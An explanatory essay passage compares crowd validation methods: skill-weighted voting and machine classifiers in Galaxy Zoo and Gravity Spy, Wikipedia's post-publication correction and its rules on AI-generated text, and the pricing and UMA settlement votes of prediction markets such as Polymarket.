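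Marshall and colleagues tested the benefit of weighting by rerunning the analysis with equal weights. In the first stage of the search, the weighted version found around 90% of the simulated lenses with very few false alarms, while the unweighted one never reached 80%. Both figures are probably too high for real lenses, because the researchers had chosen simulated lenses that were fairly easy to see.

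Multiplying the odds after each vote again assumes that the votes are independent, but Space Warps volunteers could read a discussion of an image before voting on it. If the three volunteers in the example shared a single judgment half the time, the probability after three yes votes should be only about 0.47, not 0.91. The error rates measured with gold items don't correct for this, because a separate table for each person doesn't record how often people err together.

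### How much effort SWAP saves

Beck, Scarlata and colleagues (2018), in *Integrating human and machine intelligence in galaxy morphology classification tasks*, replayed old Galaxy Zoo votes through SWAP to see how early it could have retired each galaxy. They used only the first question, whether the galaxy was smooth, and took their gold items from 3,496 galaxies that astronomers had labelled. SWAP classified 226,124 galaxies from 92 days of votes, nearly five times as many as the original rule would have retired. Its labels matched those from the full set of votes 95.7% of the time.

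Dickinson, Adams and colleagues (2022) estimated that weighting labels by skill in *Galaxy Zoo* took about 6.5 times less volunteer effort than the standard of 40 people per galaxy. That comparison favors skill weighting, because the 40 people also answered the later questions. Beck and colleagues found that, on the first question alone, simple voting needed about 3.5 times as many votes as SWAP to reach similar accuracy.

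SWAP needs fewer votes partly because it retires easy galaxies early and partly because it weights votes by each volunteer's reliability. In a simulation that gave every volunteer the same average skill, the median galaxy needed 30 votes, compared with 9 when SWAP used the volunteers' individual records. However, volunteers with nearly perfect records had such high weights that two of them could retire a galaxy by themselves, and they were occasionally wrong. Beck and colleagues therefore suggest requiring a minimum number of votes.

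### Dividing the work with machines

Beck and colleagues then added a machine classifier. They trained it on galaxies that volunteers had already settled, using five measurements, such as how concentrated and symmetrical the light was, rather than the images themselves. The classifier could retire any galaxy it classified with at least 90% confidence. Volunteers and the classifier together classified 210,803 galaxies from 32 days of votes, and their labels agreed with the original ones 93.1% of the time.

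Some of the disagreements were the volunteers' mistakes. The machine had classified 7,060 galaxies as "featured" that most volunteers had called "smooth". The researchers looked at several hundred of these and judged that most did have features. Many were plain discs without spiral arms, and for 45% of the 7,060, at least 65% of volunteers had voted "smooth". SWAP can't correct an error that common if the gold items don't reveal it. The machine was able to correct it even though it was trained on volunteers' labels, probably because these discs had measurements like those of galaxies that people had labelled correctly.

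Galaxy Zoo's current model, Zoobot, is less likely to correct the crowd because it is trained to predict how volunteers would vote. In the second part of Pearson and colleagues' survey, which had 30,676 images, Zoobot retired a galaxy if it predicted with 90% confidence that fewer than a fifth of volunteers would see features. The researchers retrained it every week on the new votes. It retired 77.8% of the images early, 528 of them before anyone had seen them. The average image needed 14 votes instead of 40, and the project processed images about 2.4 times as fast.

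This lets volunteers spend their time where the model is unsure. *The effects of image augmentations when training machine learning models in astronomy* (2026) uses Galaxy Zoo data in which most galaxies were shown to at least five volunteers, while those favoured by the selection process received more than 30 votes.

An early retirement rule that works well for one question can also hide rare objects that another question is meant to find. Zoobot's rule depended on the first question, but the question about gravitational lenses came last. When the survey was nearly over, the researchers put 22,587 images that had not received the full number of votes into a phone app and asked only whether each contained a lens. Experts accepted 57 lenses and possible lenses from the whole project, and 21 of them, more than a third, had turned up only in the app.

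Gravity Spy divides the work differently. Its volunteers and a machine classifier sort glitches, which are short bursts of noise in the LIGO gravitational-wave detectors. The classifier handles large numbers of familiar glitches but can only choose from the classes it was trained on. *Hunting for new glitches in LIGO data using community science* (Mackenzie, Berry and colleagues, 2025) reports that most of the 37,000 volunteers also sort glitches into known classes, while a few experienced ones look for new types.

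New types of glitch can make up a large part of the data. *Applications of machine learning in gravitational wave research with current interferometric detectors* (2024) describes how researchers retrained the classifier with two new classes, using examples from volunteers and detector monitoring. About 27% of the glitches at LIGO's Livingston site fell into one class and 8% into the other. Before the retraining, the classifier had no correct class for roughly a third of the site's glitches.

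Mackenzie and colleagues checked two more proposals against records from outside the crowd. The first type of glitch had occurred mostly within one hour in August 2024, when a piece of calibration equipment was malfunctioning. The volunteers had already suspected the equipment after reading LIGO's public logs. Because the fault had been fixed, the team decided not to add a class that volunteers would probably never need again.

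A volunteer made the second proposal, Vibration, in May 2019, more than six years before the paper appeared. It described glitches lasting one to four seconds. Without a Vibration class, the classifier had labeled most of the examples "Scattered Light" or "Scratchy". Microphone data showed that 90% of the Livingston examples coincided with thunderstorms, so the team agreed to add the class.

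## Correction after publication on Wikipedia

Common Voice and Zooniverse collect judgments before publishing a result. Wikipedia usually publishes an edit first and has people review it afterwards, and no set number of people has to approve it. A talk transcript from the Chaos Computer Club, a German hackers' association, describes this order as the whole idea behind the software. Nobody can claim to own an article, even one they mostly wrote.

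Because Wikipedia relies on correction after publication, it usually keeps no record of approval. At least two people have listened to a validated Common Voice clip, but a sentence that has stood on Wikipedia for a year may have been read and accepted by ten specialists, or never read by anyone who knew the subject.

Wikipedia can take the risk of publishing edits before review because damage is easy to repair. The software keeps every earlier version of a page, so an editor can restore the last good one with a click or two. This is called reverting, and it usually takes less effort than causing the damage.

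### The path of one bad edit

Suppose someone without an account edits the article on a suspension bridge to say that twelve workers died building it. The claim is invented and has no source.

The first check is automatic. ClueBot NG, a program that volunteers run on English Wikipedia, scores each new edit by how closely it resembles known vandalism. According to reframe[Tech], a German project on algorithms and the public good, the bot learns from edits people have already classified and also takes into account the user's past contributions. If the score is above a threshold, the bot reverts the edit.

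The bot's operators set that threshold by deciding how many good edits they are willing to lose. Wikipedia's ClueBot NG user page gives two settings, in a version from 2024. When the bot may wrongly revert at most 0.1% of good edits, it catches about 40% of vandalism. An older limit of 0.25% caught about 55%. Suppose 5,000 of every 100,000 edits are vandalism:

| Limit on false positives | Vandalism reverted | Good edits reverted | Vandalism left for people |
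|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1% | 2,000 | 95 | 3,000 |
| 0.25% | 2,750 | 238 | 2,250 |

The looser limit removes 750 more bad edits, but it also removes 143 more good ones, many of them probably by newcomers. The operators chose the stricter limit, so people have to find more than half of the vandalism.

The sentence about the bridge is polite and well spelled, so the bot probably won't revert it. The edit then appears in "recent changes", a running list of edits that volunteers patrol. Other machine-learning models score these edits, and patrollers can filter the list to see the most suspicious ones first. A patroller compares the old text with the new, often in a few seconds. They may not know anything about bridges, but they can see that a serious claim has no source. They can then revert the edit and leave the contributor a message explaining why.

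Edits also appear on the watchlists of editors who follow the article, so these editors can catch an error if no patroller does. They are slower, since some check their watchlists only once a week, but they're more likely to know facts about the subject, such as how many people died in a disaster.

The contributor may put the sentence back. Wikipedia forbids editors from reverting the same page more than three times in 24 hours, except for cases such as obvious vandalism, so the two sides are supposed to take the dispute to the article's talk page. There, the person who wants the sentence has to provide a source. If they keep restoring it without one, an administrator (an experienced editor chosen by other editors) can block them or stop new accounts from editing the page. The process treats each account as a different person, although one person may use several.

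Wikipedia's layers of correction can partly replace one another. In the first half of 2011, the anti-vandalism bot ClueBot NG broke down four times, for days or weeks each time. The researchers Stuart Geiger and Aaron Halfaker found in 2013 that the typical time to revert an edit almost doubled during these breakdowns. People eventually reverted the damage that the bot would have caught, so the bot mainly made corrections faster.

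### How long errors last

Editors repair obvious damage quickly. Reid Priedhorsky and colleagues estimated in 2007 that 42% of damage incidents were repaired before more than about one person had viewed them. However, 11% lasted for more than 100 views, and 0.75% for more than 1,000.

Those figures cover only damage that somebody found, because the researchers identified damage by its reverts. An unnoticed error would count as a good edit. To measure how many errors go unnoticed, researchers have to plant some and check later whether anyone has corrected them.

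In 2004, the communications scholar Alexander Halavais deliberately added thirteen errors to Wikipedia, and editors removed all of them within hours. But he had made all the changes from one account, so anyone who caught one error could look up the rest. The philosopher P. D. Magnus avoided this problem by adding false claims about philosophers to different articles from different internet addresses. Only a third to a half of them were gone after 48 hours. His result is the better estimate of how often editors remove a careful person's plausible lies in that time, though it covers one subject and dates from 2008.

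Whole articles can be false too. In 2016 Srijan Kumar, Robert West and Jure Leskovec studied hoax articles that had got past the volunteers who check new pages. Other editors flagged 90% of them within an hour of that check, but 4% were still unflagged after a month, and 1% survived for more than a year. In the same study, people shown a real article and a hoax together picked out the hoax only 66% of the time, compared with 50% for guessing.

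In 2005, the journal *Nature* ran the best-known comparison of Wikipedia with an expert-written encyclopedia. It sent specialists pairs of science entries from Wikipedia and the *Encyclopaedia Britannica* without telling them which was which. In 42 usable reviews, the specialists found 162 factual errors, omissions or misleading statements in Wikipedia and 123 in Britannica, roughly four per entry against three. Each encyclopedia had four serious errors. Britannica disputed the method, and the result is weak evidence about today's Wikipedia or subjects outside science. It does show that correction after publication can come fairly close to expert editing on topics that attract knowledgeable people.

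### Why obscure pages are checked less

Suppose one reader in 2,000 would notice the false claim about the bridge and correct it. If the article gets 2,000 views a day, the claim has an even chance of being corrected within about 17 hours. At two views a day, reaching an even chance takes nearly two years, even though the readers are just as careful. Obscure pages also tend to have few watchers, so the watchlists meant to bring an expert to the page may not alert anyone.

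From 2007 until the end of 2012, Wikipedia had an article on the "Bicholim conflict", an invented war between Portuguese colonists and the Maratha Empire in India. The article earned the site's "good article" rating. An editor eventually looked up the main sources and found that they didn't exist.

Until recently, an error that few people saw could do little harm. Sage Ross, a longtime editor, argued at the panel recorded in Wiki Education's *Wikipedia in the age of generative AI* (2026) that this has changed. Chatbots pick up new Wikipedia edits quickly, so people who want to promote a product or a cause now target even obscure articles. Someone who gets a false claim from a chatbot may never open the Wikipedia article, where they could correct it.

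### Checks before readers see a change

Wikipedia reviews some edits before publishing them. English Wikipedia applies a setting called pending changes to a small number of articles that attract persistent vandalism. When a new or unregistered user edits one of these articles, readers who aren't logged in keep seeing the last accepted version until a reviewer approves the edit. Experienced editors' changes appear immediately unless earlier edits are still awaiting review.

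New articles go through a different check. People with very new accounts have to submit a draft, which a reviewer accepts or declines. Other editors can publish directly, but a volunteer reviews the page afterwards unless the editor has a record of good articles. At least at first, an unreviewed page carries an instruction to search engines not to list it, so few people are likely to come across it even though it is public.

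German Wikipedia checks edits before publication on a much larger scale, using software called FlaggedRevs (flagged revisions). Changes by untrusted editors wait in a queue for a trusted volunteer, who can approve them, revert them or improve them before approving them. An editor becomes trusted automatically after at least 300 edits, at least 30 of them with comments.

Tran, Champion and colleagues (2022), in *The Risks, Benefits, and Consequences of Prepublication Moderation*, compared 17 language editions in the year before and the year after each one adopted FlaggedRevs. The number of bad edits that became visible fell sharply. For people without accounts, the monthly number fell by about 1.8 standard deviations. This result shows little more than that the software works, since edits that reviewers reject before publication never become visible.

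The share of edits that reviewers rejected hardly changed under FlaggedRevs, although supporters had hoped that people would take more care if they knew someone would check their work. Opponents had feared that newcomers would leave, but among registered newcomers whose first edits never became public, the predicted share who came back to edit again was 67% before FlaggedRevs and about 2% lower afterwards. Edits by people without accounts fell by about 0.6 standard deviations, although the evidence for this was weaker.

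These are averages over very different communities, and the study could easily have missed an effect smaller than 0.4 standard deviations. Tran and colleagues give the waiting times for edits by people without accounts in two editions:

| Edition | Users who can review | Median wait |
|---|---|---|
| German | 19,994 | 2 hours |
| Russian | 2,422 | More than 13 days |

A two-hour wait probably discourages few people, but a newcomer who corrects a date and sees no change for two weeks may reasonably assume the edit failed, especially since FlaggedRevs doesn't notify people of the decision. The Wikimedia Foundation, which runs Wikipedia's servers, stopped installing the system on more editions in 2017 because of technical problems and the staff time it required.

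A lighter check is to prompt people while they're still writing. Reference Check asks an editor to add a source before saving, and no reviewer has to act before the edit goes live. A randomised test in late 2025 is summarised on Wikimedia Phabricator, the developers' task tracker. Editors who saw the prompt were much more likely to add a reference, and other editors reverted fewer of their changes, but they were slightly less likely to finish their edits.

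### Arguing from sources

Under Wikipedia's rules, editors who disagree about the bridge should look for a consensus based on reliable published sources. They don't normally settle the disagreement by voting. Editors have to point to something that other editors can read, so someone who was present when the bridge was built can't cite their own memory, and an engineer can't rely on having a degree.

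Deletion discussions work the same way. Under Wikipedia's guide to deletion, any user can propose deleting a page. In disputed cases, other editors discuss the proposal, usually for a week. The person who closes the discussion is supposed to weigh the arguments, so three editors who show that no independent source covers the subject can prevail over ten who write "keep" without a reason.

Unlike a vote, this approach lets other people inspect the reasons for a decision. A Common Voice listener's "no" doesn't show whether the speaker misread a word or just had an unfamiliar accent. But anyone with the cited report can check a revert with the comment "the cited report gives three deaths, not twelve". Editors can also reopen a decision when they find a better source, because the old argument is still available for them to answer.

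It also lets people who don't know the subject do useful work. A patroller who knows nothing about bridges can still open the report and look for the number twelve. In the jury theorem, this raises p, the probability that a single validator is right, which adding votes can't do.

Discussion takes far longer than pressing a button, though, and it favours people with time and stamina. The number of people on each side still matters, since it's hard to claim a consensus when most participants disagree, and on a small language edition a determined group can control every discussion.

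Relying on sources can also produce correlated error. If several newspapers copied the same wrong figure, careful editors who check different newspapers will all confirm it. Sometimes a newspaper took the figure from Wikipedia, and editors then cite the newspaper as independent support.

### Machine-written text

Language models change the balance between writing effort and checking effort that made open editing practical. Wikipedia's essay on large language models describes an informal social contract in which editors put significant work into their contributions so that others don't have to clean up after them. A chatbot can write an article with thirty citations in a minute, but checking whether each source supports its sentence can take an afternoon.

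The damage is also harder to see. Editors used to judge an unfamiliar contributor partly by whether the writing was coherent and showed some knowledge of the subject, but Ross told the panel that AI text makes that signal unreliable. Wiki Education, which helps students and academics write for the site, reports in *Generative AI and Wikipedia* that the source a chatbot cites usually doesn't contain the claim. The Taiwanese news report *維基百科志工清理AI文章，偵測後仍要逐項查來源* (林, 2026) gives the example of the article on the beetle *Estola albosignata*. An AI-written passage in it cited real German and French publications, but they were off topic, and the French one was about a different organism.

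English Wikipedia first made the worst cases easier to delete. Deleting an article normally takes a seven-day discussion, according to heise online's *Wikipedia responds to AI flood with new rapid deletion policy*. Since August 2025, criterion G15 of the speedy-deletion policy has let an administrator skip the discussion. According to *WikiProject AI Cleanup/Policies*, the criterion covers pages that only a language model could plausibly have produced and that evidently had no reasonable human review.

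The speedy deletion rule covers articles with blatant signs of AI generation. Slashdot's *Wikipedia Editors Adopt 'Speedy Deletion' Policy for AI Slop Articles* lists leftover chatbot phrases, such as "Here is your Wikipedia article on", and citations of nonexistent or irrelevant papers. Editors must first rule out innocent explanations such as a typing error or a dead link, and one faulty citation isn't enough. According to 林, a high score from an AI detector isn't valid grounds for speedy deletion either. The page's creator can object before the deletion or ask for a review afterwards.

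This caution about detectors is sensible. In *WETBench*, a test built around tasks that Wikipedia editors use language models for, detectors trained for the purpose averaged 78% accuracy, and those without such training averaged 58%. People who use language models heavily can do better, and were right about 90% of the time in research cited by Wikipedia's WikiProject AI Cleanup guide. But when the target is rare, as with the Serengeti's hyenas, false alarms make up a larger share of what gets flagged. If ten of 100 articles are machine-written and a reader judges about 90% of each kind correctly, the reader will flag nine machine-written articles and nine human-written ones.

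Some detectors do better on particular material. Wiki Education ran one called Pangram on years of its students' work, and it flagged nothing written before ChatGPT's release in late 2022. Wiki Education's *Generative AI and Wikipedia editing* reports that the tool flagged 178 of 3,078 new articles. The organisation treats a flag as a reason to check the citations, so the final decision depends on the sources.

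The rules on writing came next, starting with a guideline of 24 November 2025 that said only that editors should not use language models to create new articles from scratch (quoted in Willison, 2025). *Wikipedia editors adopt stronger rules against AI-generated content* (Adair, 2026) reports that many editors considered it a placeholder. Editors replaced it on 20 March 2026 after a discussion among more than 40 of them, the great majority of whom supported the change. 404 Media's *Wikipedia Bans AI-Generated Content* quotes an editor explaining that reports about language models had been overwhelming the volunteers.

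As of October 2026, Wikipedia's guideline on writing articles with large language models prohibits using them to generate or rewrite article content, with two exceptions. Editors may ask a model to suggest small corrections to their own writing if they check the suggestions and the model adds no content. They may also use one to translate an article from another language's Wikipedia if they follow separate guidance. Style alone isn't enough to justify sanctions against an editor, because some people naturally write like a chatbot.

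German Wikipedia had adopted a similar ban in February 2026. Almost two-thirds of the votes were in favour, according to heise online's *Wikipedia bans AI-generated articles, AI may only assist*. Editors do sometimes decide by vote, especially when they are choosing a rule and no outside source can provide the answer.

A third measure deals with people who have added machine-written text to many articles. Under Wikipedia's guideline on presumptive removal of AI-generated content, editors may revert a series of such a person's contributions without reviewing each one. They may do this only if the person has been blocked for AI use, has become inactive or has agreed to the clean-up, or if editors have reached a consensus on a noticeboard. The edits must also match the timing and pattern of ones that were very likely machine-written. If the person was the only significant author of an article,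 editors can propose deleting it, and an administrator may delete it if nobody objects within five days.

Like Libra's proposal for synthetic clips on Common Voice, this saves a lot of work but will remove some accurate text. Any editor can restore the material, but they must first check all of it against its sources and take responsibility for it.

Since 24 September 2026, English Wikipedia has also warned people when they paste longer passages from AI chatbots. 林 describes a tool in the visual editor that recognises text copied from ChatGPT, Claude, Gemini, Copilot or DeepSeek by information copied along with it. The person pasting can remove the passage or keep it and give a reason. Text without that information, for example because someone retyped it, doesn't trigger the warning.

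These rules help little if the source itself is machine-written. The French news site Next has identified about 20,000 French-language news sites made up largely of AI-generated text. LaLIST's *Billet : Sites d’infos générés par IA* (November 2026) reported that more than 30,000 references and footnotes on Wikipedia led to 2,187 of these sites. An editor who follows such a footnote may well find that the page supports the claim, so the usual check succeeds even when the claim is false. *IA et faux médias* (Truong, 2026) announced that Next and Wikimédia France, the association that supports Wikipedia in France, are working together on a moderation tool aimed at these sites.

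## Prices and settlement votes in prediction markets

A prediction market has to settle so that traders can be paid, whereas Wikipedia editors can keep correcting an article indefinitely. Until the event, traders check each other's forecasts by moving the price. Afterwards, someone has to check what happened. Some exchanges leave that to their staff, and others put disputed cases to a vote.

### How a trade corrects a forecast

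Suppose a contract costs 50 cents and pays $1 if an event happens. Anyone who thinks the event is 80% likely expects to gain 30 cents by buying the contract, and buying pushes the price up.

This needs someone willing to trade. The economist Robin Hanson solved that problem in the early 2000s with the logarithmic market scoring rule, under which a program takes the other side of every trade. The program keeps one running figure:

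C = b ln(Σ exp(qᵢ/b)),

where qᵢ is the number of contracts it has sold on outcome i, and b is a constant that the operator chooses. A buyer pays whatever the purchase adds to C. The price of outcome i is exp(qᵢ/b) divided by the sum of all such terms.

For a yes-or-no question with b = 100 and no contracts sold, both terms equal 1, so the price of "yes" is 0.5 and C is 100 ln 2 = 69.3. To move the price to 0.8, a trader has to buy 138.6 "yes" contracts. This raises the first term to 4, the price to 4/5 and C to 100 ln 5 = 160.9. The trader pays the increase in C, which is 91.6. If the event happens, the contracts pay 138.6 and the trader earns a net 47.0; otherwise the trader loses the 91.6.

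A trader who really believes in 80% does best by stopping at 0.8:

| Moves the price from 0.5 to | Gain if right | Loss if wrong | Expected profit at 80% |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.7 | 33.6 | 51.1 | 16.7 |
| 0.8 | 47.0 | 91.6 | 19.3 |
| 0.9 | 58.8 | 160.9 | 14.8 |

The rule therefore rewards traders for reporting their actual belief, provided they ignore any effect on later trades. It also rewards traders who correct the price. If a second trader thinks 0.8 is too high and moves the price back to 0.6, they earn 69.3 if the event doesn't happen and lose 28.8 if it does. The operator subsidises the trading but can lose at most b ln 2, or 69.3, on a question with two outcomes. A larger b makes the price harder to move and increases the subsidy.

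Polymarket, a large blockchain-based exchange, used an automated market maker in its early years. *SoK* (Rahman, Al-Chami and Clark, 2025) explains that the exchange now uses an order book, which matches buyers with sellers. An order book needs no subsidy, but when few people are interested in a question, there may be nobody to correct its price.

Rahman and colleagues describe a market in which traders bet $44 million in October 2024 on whom an HBO documentary would name as the inventor of Bitcoin. Over four days, four pieces of fake evidence appeared, including a supposedly leaked email and professional-looking end credits. None moved the price much, while most of the true reports did. The film named Peter Todd, who wasn't among the 15 original candidates, so the market depended on its "other" option. This is only one market, and the researchers sorted the evidence into true and fake with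 hindsight.

### How accurate the prices are

The fairest tests ask traders about many similar questions and then check the answers. In 2015 Anna Dreber and colleagues ran markets on whether published psychology findings would replicate, meaning that another team repeating the study would find a statistically significant effect in the same direction. The traders were researchers, and the markets used Hanson's rule. If a price above 50 cents counts as a "yes", the markets correctly predicted 29 of the 41 completed replications, or 71%. A survey of the same traders beforehand was correct 58% of the time.

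Later projects covered experimental economics, social science papers from *Nature* and *Science*, and another set of psychology studies. Michael Gordon and colleagues pooled all four projects in 2021 and found that the markets had predicted 73% of 103 outcomes correctly. About half the findings had replicated, so guessing would have scored around 50%. However, surveying the traders was nearly as informative as having them trade. Market prices had a correlation of 0.58 with the outcomes, compared with 0.56 for the average survey answers. The traders were also too optimistic in the economics project, where the average price implied that 75% of the studies would replicate, but 61% did.

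The evidence from elections is more contested. *Design and Evaluation of Multi-Agent AI Oracle Systems for Prediction Market Resolution* (Kota, 2026) cites research finding that markets were closer to the result than polls 74% of the time across five US presidential elections. But Robert Erikson and Christopher Wlezien objected in 2008 that a poll measures opinion on the day, while a price is a forecast. Early poll leads usually shrink, and when Erikson and Wlezien adjusted for this, the polls did better than the market.

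Prices on large exchanges aren't always accurate. Joshua Clinton and TzuFeng Huang studied more than 2,500 political markets from the last five weeks of the 2024 US campaign. By their measure, 93% of the markets on PredictIt, a small exchange with strict betting limits, predicted the outcome better than chance, compared with 78% on Kalshi and 67% on Polymarket. The exchanges listed different questions, so the ranking is unreliable. Prices for identical contracts also differed between exchanges, which is stronger evidence of inaccuracy because it means traders had left obvious mistakes uncorrected.

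Constantin Bürgi, Wanying Deng and Karl Whelan examined over 300,000 Kalshi contracts in 2025. Prices were informative and became more accurate as contracts neared their close, but people overpaid for long shots. Buyers of contracts costing less than 10 cents lost more than 60% of their money. At that rate, ignoring fees, an event priced at 5 cents happens less than 2% of the time. A price near zero is therefore better read as "very unlikely" than as an exact probability.

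### From a proposal to a vote

All these studies compare prices with outcomes that somebody has already established. For most of its markets, Polymarket leaves that job to UMA, a blockchain project whose token holders vote on disputed questions. Every market has written rules that give a deadline and a source for the answer. After the event, according to Polymarket's documentation, settlement goes through up to five steps:

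1. A proposer names the winning outcome and deposits a bond, typically $750.
2. For two hours, anyone can dispute the proposal by depositing the same amount. If nobody does, the market settles, and the proposer gets the bond back with a reward.
3. After a dispute, a second round opens with a new proposal.
4. If someone disputes that one too, people post evidence in UMA's online chat for 24 to 48 hours.
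5. UMA's token holders vote, which takes about 48 hours.

A disputed settlement takes four to six days in all. The first dispute also leads to a vote, but the market is settled by the replacement round instead of that vote, according to OpenZeppelin (2026), a security firm that audited new code for the system. If the first proposer was merely careless, a better second proposal can settle the market in hours.

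Voters must first stake their tokens, locking them up as a deposit. According to Polymarket Guide's *Voting*, they then have 24 hours to submit encrypted votes, so nobody can see the running total, and another 24 hours to reveal them. They can vote "yes", "no", "unknown" (which pays 50 cents on every contract) or "too early" (which leaves the market open).

For a result to be valid, UMA's *DVM 2.0* requires at least five million tokens to be cast and 65% of all staked tokens to be cast for the same option. Otherwise the vote rolls over to the next round. Anyone who votes for a losing option or doesn't vote loses 0.1% of their stake, and the winning voters share the lost tokens in proportion to their stakes.

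*The Oracle Is Not Enough* (Liu, Yang and colleagues, 2026) reports the outcomes of 3,323 UMA votes from before June 2026. Of these, 54% ended in "too early", 25% in "yes", 19% in "no" and 2% in "unknown".

Polymarket can now restrict who makes proposals, to reduce premature ones. UMA's *Managed Proposers Update* (2025) sets the entry requirement at five or more proposals in the past six months, with at least 95% of them accurate. In the first month, incorrect proposals fell by 59% and disputes by 68%. Anyone can still dispute a proposal.

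### How often people dispute a settlement

Published dispute rates range from 0.4% to about 2%, partly because the sources count different things. Wen, Zhou and Huang (2026) found in *Can LLMs Help Decentralized Dispute Arbitration?* that 558 of the 140,582 markets on Polymarket by late October 2025, or 0.4%, had at least one dispute. That total included still-open markets, many of which nobody had yet had a chance to dispute. Kota's figure of about 1.5% is for proposals, and one market can have several. Asianet Newsable repeats UMA's own figure that 98% of more than 55,000 questions went through without a dispute. UMA also handles questions that don't come from Polymarket.

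Wen and colleagues' count is probably also too low. Liu and colleagues had usable data on 3,029 Polymarket markets that someone had challenged before June 2026, more than five times Wen and colleagues' count. Seven more months of trading may explain some of the difference, but to explain all of it, those months would have to include most of the disputes in Polymarket's history. The restriction on proposers also makes older rates a poor guide to current ones.

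These figures don't measure how often settlements are wrong, because a settlement counts as undisputed whenever nobody puts up $750 to challenge it within two hours. A large market has thousands of losing traders with a reason to look for a mistake, but in a small one, the person who notices a mistake may have only $20 at stake and so little reason to put up $750.

### Why voters follow the majority

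UMA has no separate source of truth to compare votes with, so it treats the winning answer as correct and penalises votes for any other. The vote is therefore a form of peer validation in which voters are paid for agreeing with each other.

Suppose 80% of the staked tokens back the winning option. A voter on that side with 10,000 tokens gains 2.5, while a voter with the same stake who chose another option loses 10. Now suppose a voter is nearly sure that the right answer is "yes" but thinks there is a 70% chance that "no" will win. The expected result of voting "yes" is 0.3 × 2.5 − 0.7 × 10 = −6.25 tokens, and that of voting "no" is 0.7 × 2.5 − 0.3 × 10 = −1.25 tokens. The voter therefore expects to lose less by voting "no", because the payoff depends on which option wins and not on which one the voter believes is right.

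UMA relies on a Schelling point, the answer people choose when they need to match others without communicating. If the evidence is clear, the truth is the obvious choice, because each voter expects the rest to see it too. Hiding the votes for the first 24 hours keeps late voters from copying early ones, but the votes still aren't independent, because voters can all read the same discussion beforehand.

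Voters also have a longer-term reason to be honest. Craig, a DL News journalist, quotes the defence that they want the whole system to stay healthy, and their tokens would presumably lose value if nobody trusted it. Liu and colleagues reply that the size of this loss isn't tied to what someone could gain from a particular market. That matters most when a few token holders have much of the voting power, or when they have bets of their own. In March 2025, a vote settled a market on a minerals deal between Ukraine and the United States as "yes" before any qualifying agreement existed.

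### The suit

The best-known failure, which did not require corrupt voters, concerned a 2025 Polymarket question about whether Volodymyr Zelensky, the president of Ukraine, would wear a suit between 22 May and 30 June. He then attended a NATO summit in a dark jacket, shirt and trousers. Wen and colleagues report that some traders considered this a suit, while others objected that it lacked a tie or that the pieces didn't match.

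Traders proposed and disputed both answers, and UMA's voters considered the question three times. Polymarket Guide's *Market Resolution and Response* gives the results:

| Dispute | Winning option | Share of the vote | "Yes" |
|---|---|---|---|
| 25 June | No suit yet | 92.7% | 7.3% |
| 30 June | No suit yet | 93.8% | 6.0% |
| 4 July | No suit | 93.3% | 5.4% |

The market settled as "no" on 8 July, after $242 million of trading. Many traders were furious. A menswear expert had told *Wired* that the outfit met the technical definition of a suit, according to The Defiant's *Polymarket Controversy Heats Up After the Zelenskyy Suit Market Resolves*. Some suspected manipulation, but UMA's co-founder denied it and The Defiant found no proof.

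The 93% agreement shows little, though it would be impressive in an ordinary jury. The jury theorem applies only when a question has a right answer, and the rules hadn't defined a suit. Voters who looked at the same photographs could disagree about the word without making any mistake about the facts. The second and third votes showed even less, because everyone knew the result of the first, which made "no suit" the safe choice whatever a voter thought of the jacket.

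Voters could choose "unknown" to say that the question had no clear answer, but only 0.02% of the final vote went to that option. UMA's payment rule discourages this choice, because a voter who alone calls a question unanswerable loses tokens. Snapshot Serengeti's volunteers, by contrast, overused their "I don't know" button.

Similar disputes have continued. Bloomberg Law's *Polymarket Is Struggling With a $59 Million Bet About Itself* (2025) describes a market on whether Polymarket's American exchange would go "live" by the end of the year. The company had opened the exchange to a small group of testers, and traders disagreed about whether that counted. Dina's *Polymarket's $345 million Iran peace bet is stuck* (2026) reports that a $345 million market on peace with Iran stalled in June 2026 over whether an interim agreement was a "permanent" end to hostilities.

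Polymarket can publish clarifications after trading begins, as long as they don't change the basic intent of the question. Clarifications help, but they give the operator some influence over the answer when people already have money on it. Writing better rules in advance would help too, but it's hard to know which words will cause trouble. The word "suit", for example, probably seemed clear enough before the dispute over Zelensky's jacket. Wen and colleagues gave four language models the rules of disputed and undisputed markets in equal numbers, and the best model told them apart only 57% of the time, though those models are now old.

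### Leaving the decision to someone else

Kalshi, an exchange regulated by the US government, settles its markets by expert review instead of a crowd vote. Kota describes how Kalshi's staff compare each outcome with a source named in advance, such as official statistics or a league's results. An Outcome Review Committee handles ambiguous cases. A known institution is responsible for each decision and voters can't override the evidence, but traders have to trust one company, and its staff have to deal with every market.

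A computer can settle the few questions that require no interpretation. Polymarket, for example, uses a data feed to settle its markets on short-term price movements. In a bitcoin market, "up" wins if the average price at the end of the period is at least as high as at the start.

Liu and colleagues propose a layered system in which token holders vote first and a trusted reviewer examines only the results that someone appeals. The vote settles the market and winners get their money at once, but the voters' stakes stay locked for a period, which was 48 hours in the simulation. If the reviewer finds that the vote was wrong, those who backed it lose their stake, and the money goes to the people they harmed. This penalty is far larger than 0.1%, and voters incur it for being wrong rather than for being outnumbered.

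The system accepts a market only if voters have staked enough on it. If an attacker could earn π by cheating and needs a share α of the votes, the total stake must be at least π/α. For example, if a false settlement would earn $650,000 and requires 65% of the votes, voters must stake at least $1 million in total, so anyone who controls the vote risks at least the $650,000 they hope to gain.

Attracting that much stake would usually be cheap. Liu and colleagues simulated the system using past Polymarket disputes and the stakes UMA voters held at the time. If checking a market costs a voter $1 on average, about $120 in rewards would be enough for 99% of the markets the system could accept. At $4 per check, it would take $480, which is less than one forfeited bond. In 24 of the 3,029 markets, the possible gain from cheating was larger than the stake needed to control the vote, so the system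 could not accept them and they would go straight to the reviewer.

The guarantee rests on three strong assumptions: someone appeals every manipulated result, the reviewer is always right, and voters who do the work always find the correct answer. The last assumption excludes the suit market, where the rules allow several readings. Liu and colleagues accept that punishing "incorrect" votes makes no sense in such markets, and they leave them outside their model. A reviewer could still give a final ruling on what counts as a suit, but so could any arbitrary procedure, such as a coin toss.

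### Questions a market can't use

A trader corrects a wrong price because doing so pays when the market settles. Without settlement, traders can profit only by guessing what other traders will pay, so betting on a popular mistake can be as profitable as betting on the truth. A market therefore needs a question whose answer people can find at an acceptable cost and within a reasonable time.

Meeting those conditions often changes the question. Dreber's traders bet on whether one particular replication would produce a significant result, not on whether the psychological finding was true, and a replication can miss a real effect by chance. Because the price forecasts the measurement, any fault in the measurement also makes the price a worse guide to whether the finding is true.

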